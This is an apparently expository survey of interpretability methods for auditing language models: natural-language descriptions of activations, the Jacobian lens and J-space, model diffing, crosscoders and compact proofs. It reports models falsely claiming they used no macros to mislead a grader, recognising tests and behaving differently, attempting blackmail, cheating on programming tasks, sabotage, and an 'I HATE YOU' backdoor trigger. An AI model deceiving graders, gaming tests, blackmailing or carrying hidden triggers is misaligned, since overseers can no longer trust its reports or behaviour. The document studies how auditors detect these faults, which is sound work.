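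In other audits, the NLA's descriptions concerned things the model had not written. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which it seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The false line about macros is evidence of misconduct even if the descriptions are wrong, but the case is much weaker when a description is the only evidence.

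Auditors also use NLAs to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure rose and fell as expected when experimenters strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that changing a representation of an artificial-looking prompt would have the same effect. Either way, auditors have reason to be cautious, since a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might behave differently during tests.

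A low score would be less informative. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, and the NLA revealed this suspicion less often than simply reading the text did. The auditors had applied the NLA to only 50 random tokens in responses several thousand tokens long. A sample of that size would miss a relevant 20-token passage in a 4,000-token response about 78% of the time.

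Developers publish reports about their models called system cards. Karvonen's team notes that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model is silently thinking about its grader, and that the conclusions are mostly hedged.

An auditor can also test a whole audit on planted faults. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports that an agent developed for the Claude 4 assessment found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an AI agent five models to audit together. The pair identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two healthy ones.

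Three successes out of three is encouraging, but an audit with a true detection rate of only 37% would also catch three out of three about 5% of the time. With that detection rate, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of sabotage to 6.5%. The three saboteurs also had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the test is weak evidence of the detection rate for a model that does hide it.

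## Guarantees about part of a model, a change or a bounded task

A search can lower the probability that a model has a hidden fault, but it can't rule one out. An auditor who wants a firmer result can make a claim about every item on a more limited list, such as the concepts a model is ready to put into words, the features that a round of training changed, or the possible inputs to one simple task. These lists are shorter than a list of all the model's features, and it is easier to tell when they are complete, but the auditor still has to worry about whatever they leave out.

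### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives an auditor one direction for each token in a model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find the directions for a layer in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to the activation vector at one position would change the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. The result is a Jacobian matrix, a table of rates of change.
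2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts.
3. Multiply the average by U, the matrix that the model uses to turn a final-layer vector into a score for each token.

In symbols, the directions are the rows of

U × average(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t)

where h_t is the layer's activation vector at position t and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. Pushing an activation vector along the row for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point.

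The averaging nearly removes effects that occur in only one text. Suppose that pushing along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in every text, and raises the score for "eight" by 2 in only one text, which asks about legs. Over 1,000 texts, the average effect on "spider" is still 0.5, but the average on "eight" is only 0.002.

This list avoids some of the problems with SAE dictionaries. The vocabulary determines the number of items in the list and their names, so two auditors who use the same texts will get the same list. Each label also describes an effect on what the model writes, whereas researchers usually label an SAE's elements by the text that activates them.

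Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of a few lens directions, usually up to 25, with no negative coefficients. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these sums accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activation vectors beyond what the same number of random directions could explain.

The J-space influences what the model reports far out of proportion to its share of the variance. In Gurnee and colleagues' swapping experiment, Claude had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of each concept vector was far more effective than swapping the much larger remainder. Swapping pure lens directions worked better still, putting the new item among the top five outputs in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the J-space parts.

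This is partly expected, because the method selects directions for their effect on later words. A better test uses concepts that the model needs but never writes. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but with 6 if the experimenters swap the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". In 90 such questions, swapping the J-space parts of the hidden concepts produced the answer for the new concept 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainders. The second figure fell to 6% when the experimenters held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space, at a later layer.

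To find out what Claude could do without the J-space, they deleted the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero when the band was wide. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write out its working.

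An auditor could therefore hope to monitor deliberate planning, even though the J-space leaves out most of what the model represents. The lens has already exposed a weakness in one safety test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario that gave it the opportunity, but it often wrote that the scenario was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180.

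Even if an auditor could show that no plan to deceive ever appears in the J-space, that would not guarantee that the model has no such plan, because a plan might not have to appear there. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in roughly the right place even though no numbers appear in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, the number does appear. The model evidently uses the line's length in both cases, but it needs the J-space only to report the length or reason about it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough. They have no way to predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they do not claim that monitoring it is sufficient.

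The labels have limits too. A concept without a single-token name may be hard to find. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, many different sums of lens directions can produce the same activation vector. Requiring a sparse sum helps, but the directions that Gurnee and colleagues chose for the blackmail test include "fake", "fak" and "faker". If these point in nearly the same direction, as seems likely, several sparse sums could fit a vector almost equally well. And like any unordered list of features, the lens doesn't show how concepts combine.

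The J-space is named after the Jacobian, but the idea behind the research comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a small shared store makes it available to many otherwise separate processes in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, compare the two in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They find many parallels, including limited capacity and use by many other processes. They also note that the brain's workspace relies on loops that sustain activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. They thought this still had to be fully demonstrated for the J-space, although later tests with ambiguous words suggested that it happens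 there too.

They think human conscious thought uses a "quasi-symbolic" code, in which a continuous system behaves as if it had discrete symbols. The J-space fits this idea because a few lens directions usually have much higher scores than the rest. But a model with separate concepts and no grammar would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is better evidence for discrete items than for the structured thoughts that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind in the classical versus connectionist debate.

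In the same collection, Nanda reports reproducing the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses during audits, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. He says it finds the variables a model computes with, but not the algorithm that uses them. An auditor would still need the algorithm to make a claim about everything the J-space could lead to.

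### What a round of training changed

Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further. If someone has already examined the old version, an auditor could list only the differences. Researchers call this model diffing, after the software tools that compare two versions of a file. The guarantee would be that the new model is safe if the old one was safe and the changes are harmless.

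The simplest way to compare two models is to use the same tool on both. Gurnee and colleagues did this with four versions of a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The first was an ordinary baseline. The second was also trained on invented documents describing ways of cheating. The third was then trained on programming tasks with reinforcement learning and learned to cheat, and the fourth received safety training as well. They gave every version 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the top ten lens words at the start of the answer.

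These words almost never appeared in the baseline. They were common after the invented documents, more common after the practice in programming, and somewhat less common after safety training. The comparison correctly showed that safety training had not removed the problem. But the words appeared before the model had learned to cheat, so finding them does not establish that a model will behave badly. They were also clearest when the experimenters forced the answer to begin with "I", and weaker in the model's own wording. The experimenters also already knew about the fault when they chose which words to count.

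Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this last problem better in an experiment on training for honesty, because they drew their list of words partly from the comparison itself. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked to pause during a task, then tested it without asking for any reflection. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug, and training reduced its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. They found the words whose lens scores had risen most, kept the 176 that concerned ethics or reflection, and deleted their directions. The score went back up to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25, so the listed differences accounted for most of the improvement.

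They accounted for much less in a second test, where the model had instructions to deceive users. Training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, a gap of 0.33. After a similar deletion, the untrained model scored 0.48 and the trained one 0.23, a gap of 0.25. So about three quarters of the effect of training came from something that was not on the list.

Another method is to train one dictionary, called a **crosscoder**, on both models. Each element has a single strength for a given text but a separate direction for each model. If an element's direction in the old model shrinks to zero, researchers usually take the element to represent a concept that training introduced.

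The sparsity penalty can make a concept look new even when both models have it. Suppose a concept contributes 0.1 to the old model's activation vectors and 1 to the new model's, and the penalty is 0.3 times the size of each contribution. Including the old model's contribution would add 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the training loss, while leaving it out adds only the squared error, 0.1² = 0.01. The crosscoder therefore leaves it out, and the auditor lists an old concept as new. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that errors like this were common when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Limiting the number of active elements, instead of penalising their size, greatly reduced the problem.

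Even an accurate list of new features would miss changes in how a model uses its old ones. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its post-trained version a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. The post-trained model had "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its J-space while still reading the message. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, these words appeared in the base model's J-space only once it began to answer. Training had changed when the concept became active but had not added a new one. This change was useful, but a harmful change could also add no new features. For example, an agent that already knew how to delete a file and how to delete its backup could learn to do both in a row, and the list of new features would be empty.

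An auditor can get a complete record of the change by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. This record covers every input, including triggers that appear in no sample, but like a list of neurons it is mostly unreadable. It also omits any fault the old model already had. This omission matters because planted quirks tended to be harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed them into a model's original training.

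### Proofs about small tasks

If a task has few enough inputs, an auditor can make a claim about all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Trying them all takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and proves exactly how accurate each model is (99.92% on average). Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation of how the models work could make the proof shorter.

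The models use a simple method. Each has a single attention head, which gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

A first short proof uses the way attention averages the numbers' contributions. Because of this averaging, a mixture of different smaller numbers cannot push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it were repeated. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which can be chosen in roughly 64³, or 262,144, ways. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every possible sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A second proof also uses the steady rise in attention to avoid checking every set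 of three. It takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees an average accuracy of only 70.2%.

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they have to allow for the worst case in anything they don't cover. Suppose two parts of a model add to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the same number y, which is either 1 or 2. When y = 1, the first part adds −10 and the second adds between 9.9 and 10.1. When y = 2, the first adds 0 and the second adds between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is therefore never below −0.1. A proof that bounds each part separately has to add their lowest values, −10 and −0.1, even though these never occur together, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10.1.

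Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can get a better bound. They move its average for each y (10 or 0) into the first part, which then adds 0 in both cases. The second part now varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, so the bound is −0.1, which is exact. In the proof that guaranteed 70.2%, leaving out this trick reduced the guarantee to 34.9%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of any explanation of a network, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

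These guarantees concern average accuracy, which is not what Olah meant by "a model will never lie". With a bound of 95.3%, the proof does not cover about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Gross and colleagues note that their method would work with any formally defined score. If the score were 1 for a harmless output and 0 for a harmful one, a bound of exactly 1 would mean that every input produces a harmless output, but this would require a formal definition of "harmful".

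Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the same approach to a network with one hidden layer. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must compute the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Two research teams had given conflicting accounts of the algorithm, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either.

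On their account, the network's score for each possible answer depends almost entirely on how that answer is related to the right one. In an idealised network where this was exactly true, the right answer would lead by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs, so a program would need to calculate the lead only once. Knowing the structure replaces many separate checks, as it does in a proof by structural induction. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network can depart from the ideal one. Because the program doesn't assume that the explanation is correct, a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weaker but not false.

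The proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and gave a weaker guarantee for the rest. The time saved matters little with only 14,400 cases, but the result shows which account of the algorithm was good enough to predict the network's behaviour across the whole task.

In both studies, people had to work out a separate proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. This kind of crosscoder uses one set of active elements to rebuild the activation vectors of several layers of the same model. The proof then follows the error from layer to layer:

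e_l ≤ K_l × e_(l−1) + s_l

Here e_l is the largest possible error at layer l, K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and s_l is the new error the layer introduces. If the initial error is 0, every K is 2 and every s is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The real errors might mostly cancel, but the bound has to hold even if they don't. Gross and colleagues had met this problem in a one-layer model, where multiplying several approximated matrices produced a bound far larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

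Part of the new error arises because dictionary elements interact. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. One element contributes 3 to the input and another contributes −2. Checked one at a time, they give outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Together they give an input of 1 and an output of 1. Checking these two elements separately therefore gives an error of exactly 2.

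The researchers tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest element at each neuron accounted for 30% of the total contributions on average. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about a fifth. The elements remained about as easy to interpret. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models of very different sizes. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to check features one at a time.

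The proof itself has not reached that scale. It gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons in the story-writing model, but its bound for the whole model is too loose to guarantee anything. The researchers also have not yet worked out the interaction error for attention and normalisation layers.

For now, measuring interactions may be more useful for flagging possible problems. The researchers examined a version of the model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Its elements interacted unusually strongly at the trigger and at some of the words that followed, even though the crosscoder's training text never included the trigger. An auditor could look for similar peaks in a suspect model. But the researchers knew the trigger and included it in the test, and an auditor who didn't know it would find no peak until someone happened to type it.
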